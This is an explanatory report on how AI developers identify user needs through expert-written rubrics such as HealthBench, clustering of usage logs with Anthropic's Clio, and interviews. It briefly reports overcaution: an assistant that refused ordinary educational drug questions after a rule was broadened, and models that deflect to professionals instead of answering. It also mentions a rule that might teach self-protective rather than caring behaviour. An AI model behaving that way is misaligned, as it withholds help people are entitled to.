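# Expert taxonomies, usage-log clustering and interviews as ways to discover what users need from AI models

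## What does it mean to discover what users need from a model?

Companies that build conversational AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train those models to prefer some kinds of answer over others. First, someone has to define what a good answer is, and for whom. Developers have three main ways to find this out. Experts can write down what an answer ought to contain. Software can sort large numbers of real conversations into groups without showing them to staff. Researchers can interview users, or read what users have written and label it by hand. Each method produces a different list of needs, partly because each has its own flaws and partly because they measure different things.

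### Requests, needs and criteria

A user describes a mole on her arm and asks whether it looks dangerous. Her question is a request, meaning what a person types or asks for in a conversation. A need is the benefit she seeks from the model, whether or not she asks for it explicitly. Here, she may need to decide whether to see a doctor. A behavioral criterion describes how a model should behave, in enough detail to train on or to score an answer against. One criterion here would be that the answer "says which signs call for an examination".

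People with different needs can ask the same question, such as whether a mole is dangerous. Someone who has already booked an appointment may want to know whether to bring it forward, while a medical student may want to learn how to tell moles apart. "Probably not" would answer the question both times, but it wouldn't give the patient any basis for deciding or teach the student anything.

Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (2015), a reprint of a 1968 article, describes four levels of need. The visceral need is real but unexpressed, the conscious need is the person's mental description of it, the formalized need is a formal statement of it, and the compromised need is the question the person puts to an information system. A reference librarian works back from the compromised need by finding out, for example, why the person is asking and what kind of answer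 they expect. A model that receives one typed line about a mole has only the compromised need to work from, unless it asks a question back.

Market researchers make a similar distinction but pay more attention to wording. In *The Voice of the Customer*, Griffin and Hauser (1991) defined a customer need as a description, in the customer's own words, of the benefit that a product or service should provide. They separated needs from solutions because teams that settle on a solution early miss better ones. For example, Hewlett-Packard improved the graphics of its LaserJet III printer by rearranging the dots on the page. If the company had settled on more dots per inch, it would have missed a cheaper and more effective printer.

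Customers rarely state a need outright, so an analyst has to infer it. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser, 2026) describes a buyer who complained that a new toothbrush lacked the 30-second timer of the old one. The complaint is an opinion and the timer is a solution, but the need that a professional analyst drew from the review was to know how long to spend on each step of oral care. Analysts also have to find the right level of detail. "Ease of use" is too general to act on, while a requirement to dry in 20 minutes at 70% humidity is too narrow to leave room for ideas. In the mole example, "get good health information" would be too general, and "learn whether a six-millimetre brown mole on the forearm is malignant" too narrow.

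AI developers have taken up the distinction in their rulesets, the behavioral criteria they publish for their models. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's model to attend to a user's "immediate desires", the specific outcome requested, and to the "final goals" behind the request. They add "background desiderata", standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out those goals. Someone who wants a bug fixed, for example, probably wants the program to stay in the same programming language. Such standards are hard to discover by asking people. OpenAI takes a similar position in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, a post of October 2026. It presents a ruleset reorganized around five values and argues that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions to understand human intentions and values.

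### What developers do with a criterion

One use is training. Askell and colleagues say the constitution plays a crucial role in how Anthropic trains Claude, although much of it favors judgment over strict rules, so it contains fewer criteria in the narrow sense than its length suggests. Another use is scoring one answer with a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a second model applies. An answer to the mole question might earn points for naming the warning signs and lose them for a confident diagnosis. Product teams use lists of needs more loosely, to decide what to build next. If many users are trying to decide whether to see a doctor, a team might build a way to read photographs of skin or to book an appointment.

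A poorly chosen criterion can do damage beyond the case its author had in mind. Askell and colleagues give the example of the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Their current understanding of training is that a model that learns to follow this rule even where it does the person no good may generalize to caring more about covering itself than about the person. The equivalent for the mole would be "always tell the user to see a doctor", which is easy to write and score but nearly useless to someone deciding whether to go.

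### Three ways to make the list

An expert taxonomy works top-down. Experts first choose a set of categories, usually in levels from broad to narrow, such as health, then skin, then moles, and then fit cases to them. A dermatologist, for example, would start from what medicine knows about skin cancer and write a rule that when a user describes a mole, the model should name the changes in size, shape or color that call for an examination. The dermatologist can write this rule even if no user has asked about moles, so the method can cover dangers that users have not noticed. Its output is also already close to a usable criterion. But the method depends on the expert's view of what people ought to get.

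Clustering works bottom-up, automatically grouping similar conversations from a usage log (a stored record of real conversations between people and a model) without categories given in advance. The mole question would fall into a group with a title such as "Assess whether a skin change is dangerous" and a count, say 4,000 conversations in a million (the figure is invented). Neither a dermatologist nor an interviewer could supply that count. But the group consists of requests, and its title would be the same whether the people asking were deciding whether to see a doctor or revising for an exam.

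Interviews and hand coding also work bottom-up, on far fewer people. Coding here means reading text and attaching labels to passages. If an interviewer asked the user with the mole about her conversation, she might say, "I didn't want to waste the doctor's time if it was nothing." A researcher could label that passage "deciding whether a visit is justified" and look for the same concern in other transcripts. The researcher could keep interviewing until no new categories appear, a point called saturation. The user's answer gives the reason for her request, which users often don't type. But it comes from one person, who may misremember or may prefer to sound considerate.

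Real projects mix these methods. For *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) read and coded 1,193 public conversations between people and AI models, and used earlier research to cover kinds of request that were rare in their sample, such as questions about the news. They identified 57 request types under six broad modes of interaction. Despite the word "needs" in the title, they classify what users visibly do, and they acknowledge that the need behind a request may remain ambiguous. The mole question would probably fall under their type "evaluative judgment", along with many questions unrelated to health.

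### Three different questions

*Taxonomy of social need* (Bradshaw, 1972) distinguishes four things that administrators and researchers in the social services meant by "need". Normative need is what an expert defines as need by comparing people's situation with a desirable standard. Felt need is what people say they want when asked. Expressed need is felt need turned into action, as when people join a waiting list. Expert taxonomies record normative need, interviews record felt need and usage logs record expressed need. The fourth kind, comparative need, exists where people do not receive a service but resemble those who do. A developer would look for it among people who resemble current users but have never used the product.

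An expert taxonomy lists what experts think should be provided, a log records what people ask for, and an interview records what people say they want. Two of these methods can give different results without either being wrong. A man who has not noticed the mole on his back is in need by a dermatologist's standard, but he will not ask a model about it or mention it in an interview. Bradshaw's example is fluoride in the water supply, which public health experts accepted as a need long before the public felt or demanded it. Conversely, a woman who asks every week about the same harmless mole fills the log with requests and would tell an interviewer about her worry, though the dermatologist sees no medical need. Experts might call her need inappropriate, but Bradshaw allowed that in such cases the experts' judgment may be the inappropriate one.

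Bradshaw considers none of the three kinds of need sound on its own. Experts set conflicting standards and may judge other people's lives by the norms of their own class. People asked about their needs are limited by what they know is available, and many are reluctant to admit a loss of independence. The waiting list is the easiest measure to obtain but the least adequate, because it keeps people who have since solved their problem and leaves out those whom the rules exclude. A usage log has much the same defect. It is easy for the company that holds it to obtain, but it includes only people who came to the model and thought their question worth typing.

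Someone must then decide which of these needs a service should try to meet. Bradshaw wanted researchers to report how much there was of each kind of need, and policymakers to state openly which combinations they would treat as "real need". Similarly, after describing what people need, a developer must decide what a model should do.

### Four yardsticks and a missing answer key

This report compares the methods on four criteria. Coverage is the share of a population's needs that a method finds. Resources include the money spent on collecting data and the hours people spend reading and interpreting it. Bias is a systematic lean toward some people, topics or values. Stability is the degree to which a method produces the same list of needs when repeated by other people, on another sample or at another time. Shelby and colleagues think that categories language models derive from a single log may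 be brittle and may need rebuilding for every new dataset.

The choice of log alone can considerably bias a developer's estimate of what users ask for. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied one request taxonomy to three public collections of AI conversations. Role-play or social simulation appeared in 3.0% of conversations in WildChat, 7.6% in ShareGPT and 9.3% in LMSYS. Requests for advice, guidance or recommendations appeared in about 29% of conversations in both WildChat and LMSYS, but in 57.4% of those in ShareGPT. Some of the gap in advice may be an artifact of labeling, since a conversation can have several labels and those in ShareGPT have about 3.3 on average, compared with 2.3 in WildChat. The number of labels cannot explain the differences in role-play, because LMSYS has the fewest labels per conversation and the most role-play.

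Coverage is harder to check, because no complete list of needs exists. People do not voice all their needs, sometimes because they do not imagine that anyone could meet them. The total also depends on how finely an analyst divides needs. Griffin and Hauser expected discussions about a product to produce 200 to 400 needs, whereas Timoshenko and colleagues describe analysts who typically narrow their findings to between 80 and 120. If calling something a need is partly a value judgment, as Bradshaw held, two careful people could agree on every fact about a population and still count its needs differently.

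Researchers can estimate how many needs their interviews missed. Griffin and Hauser interviewed 30 people about portable devices for carrying and storing food, such as coolers and picnic baskets, and merged the results into 220 needs. Thirty-eight of those needs came from only one person each. So many single mentions suggest that the interviews missed other needs by chance. Using a statistical model fitted to the counts, Griffin and Hauser estimated that they had found about 90% of the total. That total excludes needs that no customer would mention in this kind of interview.

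A stopping rule is another substitute for a complete list. Shelby and colleagues tested their finished taxonomy on 294 fresh conversations and placed all 1,247 user messages without adding a high-level category. This is decent evidence that the broad categories hold for the two collections they sampled. It is weaker evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because the scheme has a place for uninterpretable messages, which makes it easier to fit every message, and because logs can't show what people never typed.

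### Finding a need and ranking it

A list of needs does not show which ones matter most. Griffin and Hauser treat identifying needs, arranging them in a hierarchy and setting priorities among them as separate tasks, each with its own data. They also tested whether importance could be inferred from how often people mention a need. For the food carriers, they had customers rate the importance of each need on a nine-point scale and compared the ratings with the interviews. Customers were no more likely to mention the important needs than needs in general.

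Asking people directly about importance worked better. A consumer-goods company asked customers how important seven primary needs were, then wrote seven product concepts, each stressing one need. The ranking of needs by stated importance correlated with the ranking of concepts by customer interest at 0.89 or higher, depending on the survey scale. The study covered only one company and seven concepts, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

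The counts that come with clusters also shouldn't be treated as a measure of importance. The food-carrier result does not transfer directly to them, because a count in a log differs from a mention in an interview. Still, questions about moles are presumably far rarer than requests to rewrite an email, and a wrong answer about a mole can delay a cancer diagnosis by months. A developer can learn from the counts how often a criterion will apply, but has to ask users or experts how much harm follows when a model fails to meet it.

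## How do experts write criteria, and what do their lists leave out?

Experts who write criteria top-down usually choose a source of authority, divide the subject into categories, write rules for each category, test the rules on cases and then revise them.

### From a source of authority to a rule

The criteria experts write depend largely on which authority they start from. For a dermatologist writing criteria for questions about moles, clinical guidelines would lead to a rule about naming warning signs. The law on who may give a diagnosis would lead to a rule against presenting a guess as a diagnosis. The principle that patients should make their own decisions would lead to a rule that the answer should help the user decide whether to see a doctor. All three rules are reasonable, but a dermatologist who consulted only the guidelines might never write the last one.

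For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 141 physicians in China built a medical test of 2,500 cases and sorted them into 36 specialties and 12 kinds of task. A second physician reviewed every case. In a pilot, short lists of criteria missed the core of a case, while long ones included too many minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the team set the number at 30 per case, all yes-or-no questions. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case. Others recur across many cases and cover matters such as clear communication and compliance with local regulations.

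Testing a rule on cases can show that it is too broad. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a medical assistant they built at the company TietAI. One rule made the assistant check drugs against the patient's condition before it wrote a document. For example, if a user asks it to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide to a patient with diarrhea and a fever, it should add a warning or refuse, because physicians advise against the drug in that situation. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco extended the rule to every kind of task, the assistant's score on a sample of 50 cases fell by 13.8 percentage points, because it started refusing educational requests that merely mentioned drugs. They then limited the rule to prescriptions, discharge handouts and similar documents. Experts also tend to change their criteria as they grade answers.

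### From three words to long rulesets

AI companies' first rulesets were very short. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. *Desired behaviors* (Schwerzmann and Campolo, 2025) traces how other companies adapted these three criteria. OpenAI replaced honesty with truthfulness, while DeepMind replaced it with correctness and wrote 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow.

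Words this general don't explain how to score an answer. For InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rate answers from 1 to 7 and record on a form, among other things, whether each answer failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the contractors' preferences and used its predictions to train InstructGPT. In practice, the meaning of "harmless" therefore depended on how the contractors interpreted the form. OpenAI had screened them for their ability to spot sensitive content. Schwerzmann and Campolo see this screening as an early, unstated form of alignment, because the contractors had to share the researchers' judgment before they could teach it to a model.

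Current rulesets, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, are much longer, and the constitution also explains the reasons for the behavior it prescribes. Reasons can cover cases that nobody thought to list, which is an advantage over a form with fixed questions. However, two people who have read the same reasons may disagree about whether a particular answer complied with them.

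### A medical rubric in detail

Physicians have written much more specific criteria. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria. Most of the conversations are synthetic. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated them from material physicians had listed, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance and realism before physicians wrote criteria for each one. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergencies, missing context and uncertainty. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model decides whether an answer meets it.

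Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example that is easy to score by hand. A clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia has a large joint bleed that clotting-factor treatment has not stopped, and that the patient's blood pressure is still falling. The medical assistant made by the researchers' company recommends fluids and more clotting factor, but doesn't give a dose or tell the clinician to call for help.

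| Criterion | Points | Does it apply? | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |
| Total | | | −3 |

The score is the total points awarded divided by the total positive points available, so here it is −3/25, or −0.12. If the same answer had opened by telling the clinician to call the intensive care team, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The physicians made this omission count twice, as a missed reward and as a penalty, and it outweighs everything else in the answer.

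Ravichandran and colleagues describe a version of the scoring that raises any negative result to zero. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *HealthBench-Psych* that OpenAI's own scoring code limits only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. The difference matters for safety because, if every negative score became zero, a dangerous answer would score no lower than an empty one.

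Other criteria look more like personal taste. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of the rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone and who is "pretty sure it's not an emergency". An answer earns 9 points for instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advising the user to text less and call more. It loses 5 if it does not recommend professional help if numbness develops or symptoms such as tingling and weakness get worse. On these three criteria, an answer that gave only the instructions, however good, would score (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27. The penalty is reasonable because many users would not know that numbness is a warning sign. It is harder to defend giving 6 points for the advice to call more, which would not help people who text because they can't call.

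### How far the physicians agreed

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who did that at random would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

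Differences in strictness between physicians explained very little of the disagreement. Missing context and ambiguous wording mattered more, with physicians splitting in 28.0% of such cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the uncertainty was about a question medicine has not settled, they split in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. These differences explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

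These judgments also cover only 34 "consensus criteria", which several physicians had validated beforehand. They provide no evidence about the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, such as the one about making phone calls. A physician who agrees that an answer meets a criterion may still think the criterion is poor.

### A successor, and a puzzle about physicians' own answers

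In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians ask about patient care, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the criteria, and OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. As a baseline, OpenAI had physicians answer tasks in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that the physicians' answers scored 0.437, below OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 (0.481) and its product for clinicians (0.590).

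Zheng and colleagues found a similar result in China. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers, which met 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average.

Physicians may do so badly on tests that physicians wrote because they leave out things a patient ought to hear. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports some evidence for this. A panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than answers from other physicians, and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the physicians' low scores.

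Alternatively, the criteria may require more than a good answer needs. Someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous probably doesn't want a reply covering 30 points. Physicians writing criteria list everything that could matter, but they would have to choose among those points when answering a patient. I suspect both explanations are partly right, but we can't separate them using the scores alone.

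### An ethical tradition as training data

Experts can also start from a moral or religious tradition. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven scholars spent about a year turning a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law into training data. Under this framework, for example, an answer should separate facts from moral judgments and distinguish views that most scholars share from those of a minority. The framework does not set a position on every question.

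The scholars worked in three teams. They sometimes began with a distinction they wanted a model to respect, such as that between scholarly consensus and legitimate disagreement, and then wrote a question to test it. For each question, they compared answers from three models and rated each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept the question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. They then wrote a better answer, edited an existing one or, in about a fifth of cases, adopted a model's answer unchanged. This produced 2,782 good answers. They also matched good answers with rejected ones to make 5,386 pairs that can be used to teach a model which of two answers to prefer.

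To test the data, the researchers trained one version of a small open model on a general collection of nearly three million examples, and another on the same collection plus the scholars' 2,782 answers. The leaders of the three teams compared the two versions' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which version had produced which answer. They preferred the version trained on the scholars' answers in 51.3% of 450 judgments and the other version in 14.4%. In the rest, they called a tie or failed both answers. Adding the preference pairs brought no statistically significant improvement.

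This effect is striking because the scholars' answers made up only about one in a thousand of the training examples. It is weaker evidence that the answers got better by anyone else's standard. The three judges had helped to shape the framework. Each of them preferred the newly trained version overall, but they often disagreed about individual questions, with an agreement score of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new answers were also longer, averaging 340 words against 152, and the judges tended to prefer longer answers. Sencar and colleagues point out that the framework calls for context and explanation, which make answers longer, but they accept that they cannot rule out a preference for length itself.

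### What experts notice and users do not

The strongest argument for expert lists is that they can account for problems that are rare but grave. Of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, Flathers and colleagues classed only 19 as mainly about suicide or self-harm. A developer who ranked needs by frequency would put these conversations near the bottom, but an expert can give them as many criteria and as much weight as the danger warrants. The hemophilia rubric works this way. Very few users will ask that question, but for those who do, the instruction to call for help matters more than the rest of the answer.

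Experts can also cover dangers that users don't know about. In one *ClinConsensus* case, a cancer patient on immunotherapy may have developed lung inflammation as a side effect. All 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested left out the same diagnostic tests and treatment steps. A patient would probably have found those answers helpful and had nothing to complain about in an interview.

A user who asks for a translation of a medicine leaflet has made a clear request, and software that groups conversations would file it under translation. But it takes someone who knows about drugs to see that the leaflet is unsafe, and someone who knows a country's rules to say what a model may tell patients there.

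### Whose standard is it?

Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2021 that they chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" because these criteria were easy to remember and appeared to cover most of "what we want from an aligned AI". Schwerzmann and Campolo call this reasoning circular. An aligned AI is supposed to be one that behaves as people want, so the researchers are in effect justifying the criteria they want by saying that they want them. The reasoning also leaves open who "we" are. Schwerzmann and Campolo regard that as a political question and argue that companies keep it out of public debate by treating it as technical.

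The researchers could reply that they presented the choice as practical rather than proven and, as Schwerzmann and Campolo acknowledge, recognized that the three values can conflict and that others may matter. This is a fair defense of a first draft, but it is less convincing once other companies have copied the draft and trained widely used products on it. Publishing reasons, as Anthropic now does, helps somewhat, because outsiders can't argue with a slogan the way they can with a reason. A stronger check is to let other people write rules and compare the results, as the STELA project did with community groups.

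Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection, which applies even to experts whom everyone trusts. They write that in the 1990s medicine moved from relying solely on individual experts' opinions toward using data on patient outcomes. They think medical AI is repeating the old mistake, because developers often treat physicians' opinions as the correct answer. If a model gave a better answer than the physicians who wrote the rubric, it would lose points for it. They want developers to train and test models on the outcomes of real treatments.

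This seems right for questions about which treatment works. But many criteria concern other things, such as whether an answer admits uncertainty or uses words a patient can understand, and treatment records will rarely settle those. No one will run a trial that withholds the advice to call for help from half the clinicians with a bleeding patient, either. For such criteria, expert judgment may be the best evidence available.

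### What people actually ask

Experts may also write good criteria for questions that don't represent what users ask. Flathers and colleagues had three clinicians pick out the mental-health conversations in HealthBench, which has no labels for medical topics, and they found 610. The largest group, with 112 conversations, concerned mental health around pregnancy and birth, followed by anxiety with 84. Users' own questions probably don't have this mix, which likely reflects how OpenAI and its physicians generated the conversations. Flathers and colleagues add that earlier tests of mental-health advice focused on detecting suicide risk and making diagnoses, whereas most real use probably consists of open-ended requests for help.

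That claim is only "likely" because they did not count real requests. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) started from real questions, but it compared AI systems rather than sets of questions, so it does not show how much of what clinicians ask is missing from HealthBench. Researchers took questions that clinicians had put to OpenEvidence, a medical AI system, and rewrote them to protect privacy. Physicians then compared four systems' answers to 620 of these questions. The researchers added HealthBench questions only to check their results.

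The Islamic-ethics data are more direct evidence that a list depends on who writes it. The three teams shared a framework and a set of broad topics, but one wrote about 100 questions on the history and ideas of Zionism, another wrote mostly about theology, and the third concentrated on misconceptions about Islam and the life of the Prophet. Sencar and colleagues used software to find the ten questions most similar to each question. On average, 80% of those ten came from the same team as the original question, compared with the 39% expected if the teams' questions were mixed at random. A fourth team would presumably have added topics of its own.

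Sencar and colleagues reply that they did not aim to collect a representative sample. They wanted questions that existing models answered badly, which is a sensible way to choose training examples because a model learns little from questions it already handles well. They also warn against reading the data as a survey of what Muslims believe. But a developer who wanted to know what Muslim users ask a model about would need other data.

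OpenAI has partly met the objection in medicine. The conversations in HealthBench Professional come from physicians, who presumably know what physicians need help with, but this doesn't help identify what patients need. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and their questions include how to deal with insurance and what to ask at an appointment. A physician writing a list from medical knowledge alone could easily leave both out.

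## How does clustering turn private conversations into a list of uses?

A physician writing criteria may never think of questions about insurance claims, but a developer's usage log would contain plenty of them. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why companies reveal so little about how people use their models: users share sensitive matters, human reviewers would face repetitive and sometimes distressing text, competitors could learn from whatever a company published, and there are millions of messages a day. Anthropic's system Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, uses language models instead of human reviewers to read the conversations. Analysts see only the titles, descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations.

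### From a conversation to a sentence

Clio starts from a sample, such as one million Claude conversations from October 2024. From each conversation, it extracts "facets", which are attributes an analyst wants to compare. A simple program can compute some of these, such as the number of messages. Others require judgment, so a small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The instructions tell the model to answer in English, in at most two sentences, and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns.

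Tamkin and colleagues illustrate Clio's summaries with conversations from the public WildChat collection. In one, someone who plays the game Jailbreak asks why their crew would want to play ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews are online rather than when they're offline. The player asks for an answer that doesn't focus on generic points such as improving one's skill. In the model-written summary, the user wants reasons to play ranked matches against top crews, beyond generic skill improvement. This is accurate but omits the comparison with times when the top crews are offline. Clio groups conversations by their summaries, so a detail missing from a summary can't affect which group the conversation is placed in.

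### From sentences to groups

Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map with 768 dimensions. The model has learned to place sentences with similar meanings close together. "Check whether a mole is dangerous" and "judge whether a skin spot needs a doctor" share few words, but they should end up near each other and far from "fix a memory error in a program".

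Clio then divides the points into groups with a standard algorithm called k-means, where k is the number of groups and the analyst chooses it in advance. The algorithm places k centers among the points and assigns each point to the nearest center. It moves each center to the average position of its points, then repeats both steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

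$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x_i\in C_j}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here x is the position of a summary, C is a group and μ is the group's center. J is the sum of the squared distances between each summary and the center of its group.

Suppose four summaries lie at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line. With two groups, the centers settle at 1.5 and 9.5, and J is 4 × 0.25, or 1. With one group, the center is at 5.5 and J is 65. With four groups, every summary is its own center and J is 0. Adding groups never raises the lowest possible J, so minimizing J can't determine how many uses there are. The analyst decides how finely to divide the uses by choosing k, much as a market researcher decides whether "ease of use" is one need or twenty. The number of groups Anthropic uses can reach many thousands, and it keeps the exact numbers secret because people could use them to work out how much coordinated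 misuse could escape notice.

The borders between groups are also somewhat arbitrary. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum that k-means divides into neighborhoods. A question about whether a mole justifies paying for a dermatologist falls between health and money, and k-means assigns it to the group with the nearer center.

### From groups to a hierarchy

A larger model reads 50 random summaries from inside each group and 50 from just outside it, to help it find a title that distinguishes the group. When the facet is the user's request, the title must be an instruction, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party", which makes the list easy to read.

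Thousands of titles are too many to browse, so Clio groups the groups. It embeds their titles and descriptions, gathers them into neighborhoods of about 40, and has the model propose broader categories for each neighborhood. The model merges duplicate categories, assigns each group to the best fit, and renames the categories to match what they now contain. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough. In one example, 1,000 groups become 100 and then 10. The Jailbreak question passes through these levels:

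| Level | What the title covers |
|---|---|
| Base | Advice about strategy and rankings in competitive games |
| Intermediate | Analysis of strategy in competitive games and in the sports business |
| Top | Making and analyzing media and entertainment of all kinds |

The base title is fair. The intermediate title adds sports business, which the player never mentioned, and the top title fits a film review better than the player's conversation. In the same examples, a question about philosophy and one about the load on a graphics chip both fall under the top category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A developer who wants to write criteria will find the base level much more useful.

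Even there, the player's request to avoid generic advice is missing. That request was the best clue to what would make an answer good. It suggests that a model should give a different answer when a user rules out the obvious one, a criterion that applies to any subject. Users who make the same request about recipes or tax returns end up in other groups, so the request they share doesn't appear in any title.

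### The question decides the list

To find such users, a developer has to change the facet question. Suppose the model tells the woman with the mole to see a doctor, and she replies that she had asked which signs to look for. Another user has the same kind of exchange about seeing a lawyer. If the facet question is "What task is the model being asked to perform?", one conversation is grouped under health and the other under law. If the question is "What did the user complain of?", they could both fall into a group with a title such as "Recommends a professional instead of answering". Grouping by task shows a developer which subjects to prepare for, while grouping by complaint comes much closer to a behavioral criterion.

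In 2026, three outside research groups each studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations to answer questions that a list of topics could not, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes. A Stanford lab asked what kind of work people hand over and who directs it. It found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations and set the direction in nearly three-quarters. An Oxford lab asked how people felt, and found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, compared how long coding tasks took with estimates of how long they would have taken without AI.

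A badly worded question can produce findings that aren't in the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a facet about each user's attitude to running. The model might record that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Likewise, a question about complaints needs a "no complaint" option, or the model will find a complaint in every conversation. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading groups.

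The outside teams had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the model's answers with the conversations. But people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations behind a title.

Clio's titles can also make problems look worse than they are. The model that writes them is instructed to describe harmful behavior specifically and to slightly prefer titles that do so. This helps a safety team looking for abuse, but Anthropic warns that a title may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and giving legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A developer who counted every conversation under such a title as a failure could train a model against behavior that was mostly fine.

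### What the privacy layers remove

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that summarizes conversations has instructions to omit private information.
2. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that writes titles and descriptions has the same instructions to omit private information.
4. A final model checks the titles and descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

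"Private" here includes anything that could identify a small organization or a village of 100 people. Tamkin and colleagues combine the layers because none is reliable on its own. For instance, the summary of the Jailbreak conversation includes the game's name even though the instructions forbid proper nouns.

The minimum group size has the largest effect on a list of needs. If the minimum were 50 conversations, for example, a use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, too few to form its own group. One person's 500 conversations about a rare disease would not qualify either, because they come from a single account. In the 2026 studies, Anthropic also merged groups that were too small to release separately, so some published groups combine unrelated activities.

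When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. The staff who enforce its rules can therefore see rare uses that are missing from the list other staff see.

Researchers can also find a rare use by asking about it specifically. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Even if the whole sample came from the United States, that would be about 25 conversations, which clustering could easily merge into a larger group. Anthropic could report the figure because it already knew what to look for.

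### How far to trust the groups

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. Most of the faulty summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. Some omissions are unavoidable because Clio puts each conversation in only one group, and Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. If someone asks about a mole at the end of a long exchange about holiday plans, the question may not be counted under health.

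The researchers tested the whole system on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide these into narrower ones and write conversations for each. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of conversations, about harmful subjects, it was 84%.

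These figures overstate how well the method works. Claude wrote each conversation to fit a category, so the topic was probably much clearer than when a real user changes the subject halfway through. Claude models also summarized and sorted the conversations, and they may define topics the same way as the model that wrote them. Above all, Clio formed the small groups itself, but the researchers then supplied the 20 correct categories to sort them into. So the 94% mostly measures how well Clio can sort conversations into known categories, while a developer would use Clio to discover unknown ones.

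When Clio had to create the broad categories as well, Tamkin and colleagues judged the results by inspection and found most of them sensible. Some were odd, such as a category that combined many of the questions about geopolitics with troubleshooting technology. The tests covered only the topics of conversations, so Anthropic warns against citing the accuracy figures for questions about a model's behavior or a user's emotions. The evidence is therefore weakest for the question about complaints, which would be the most useful one for writing criteria. A second run on the same data would produce different groups.

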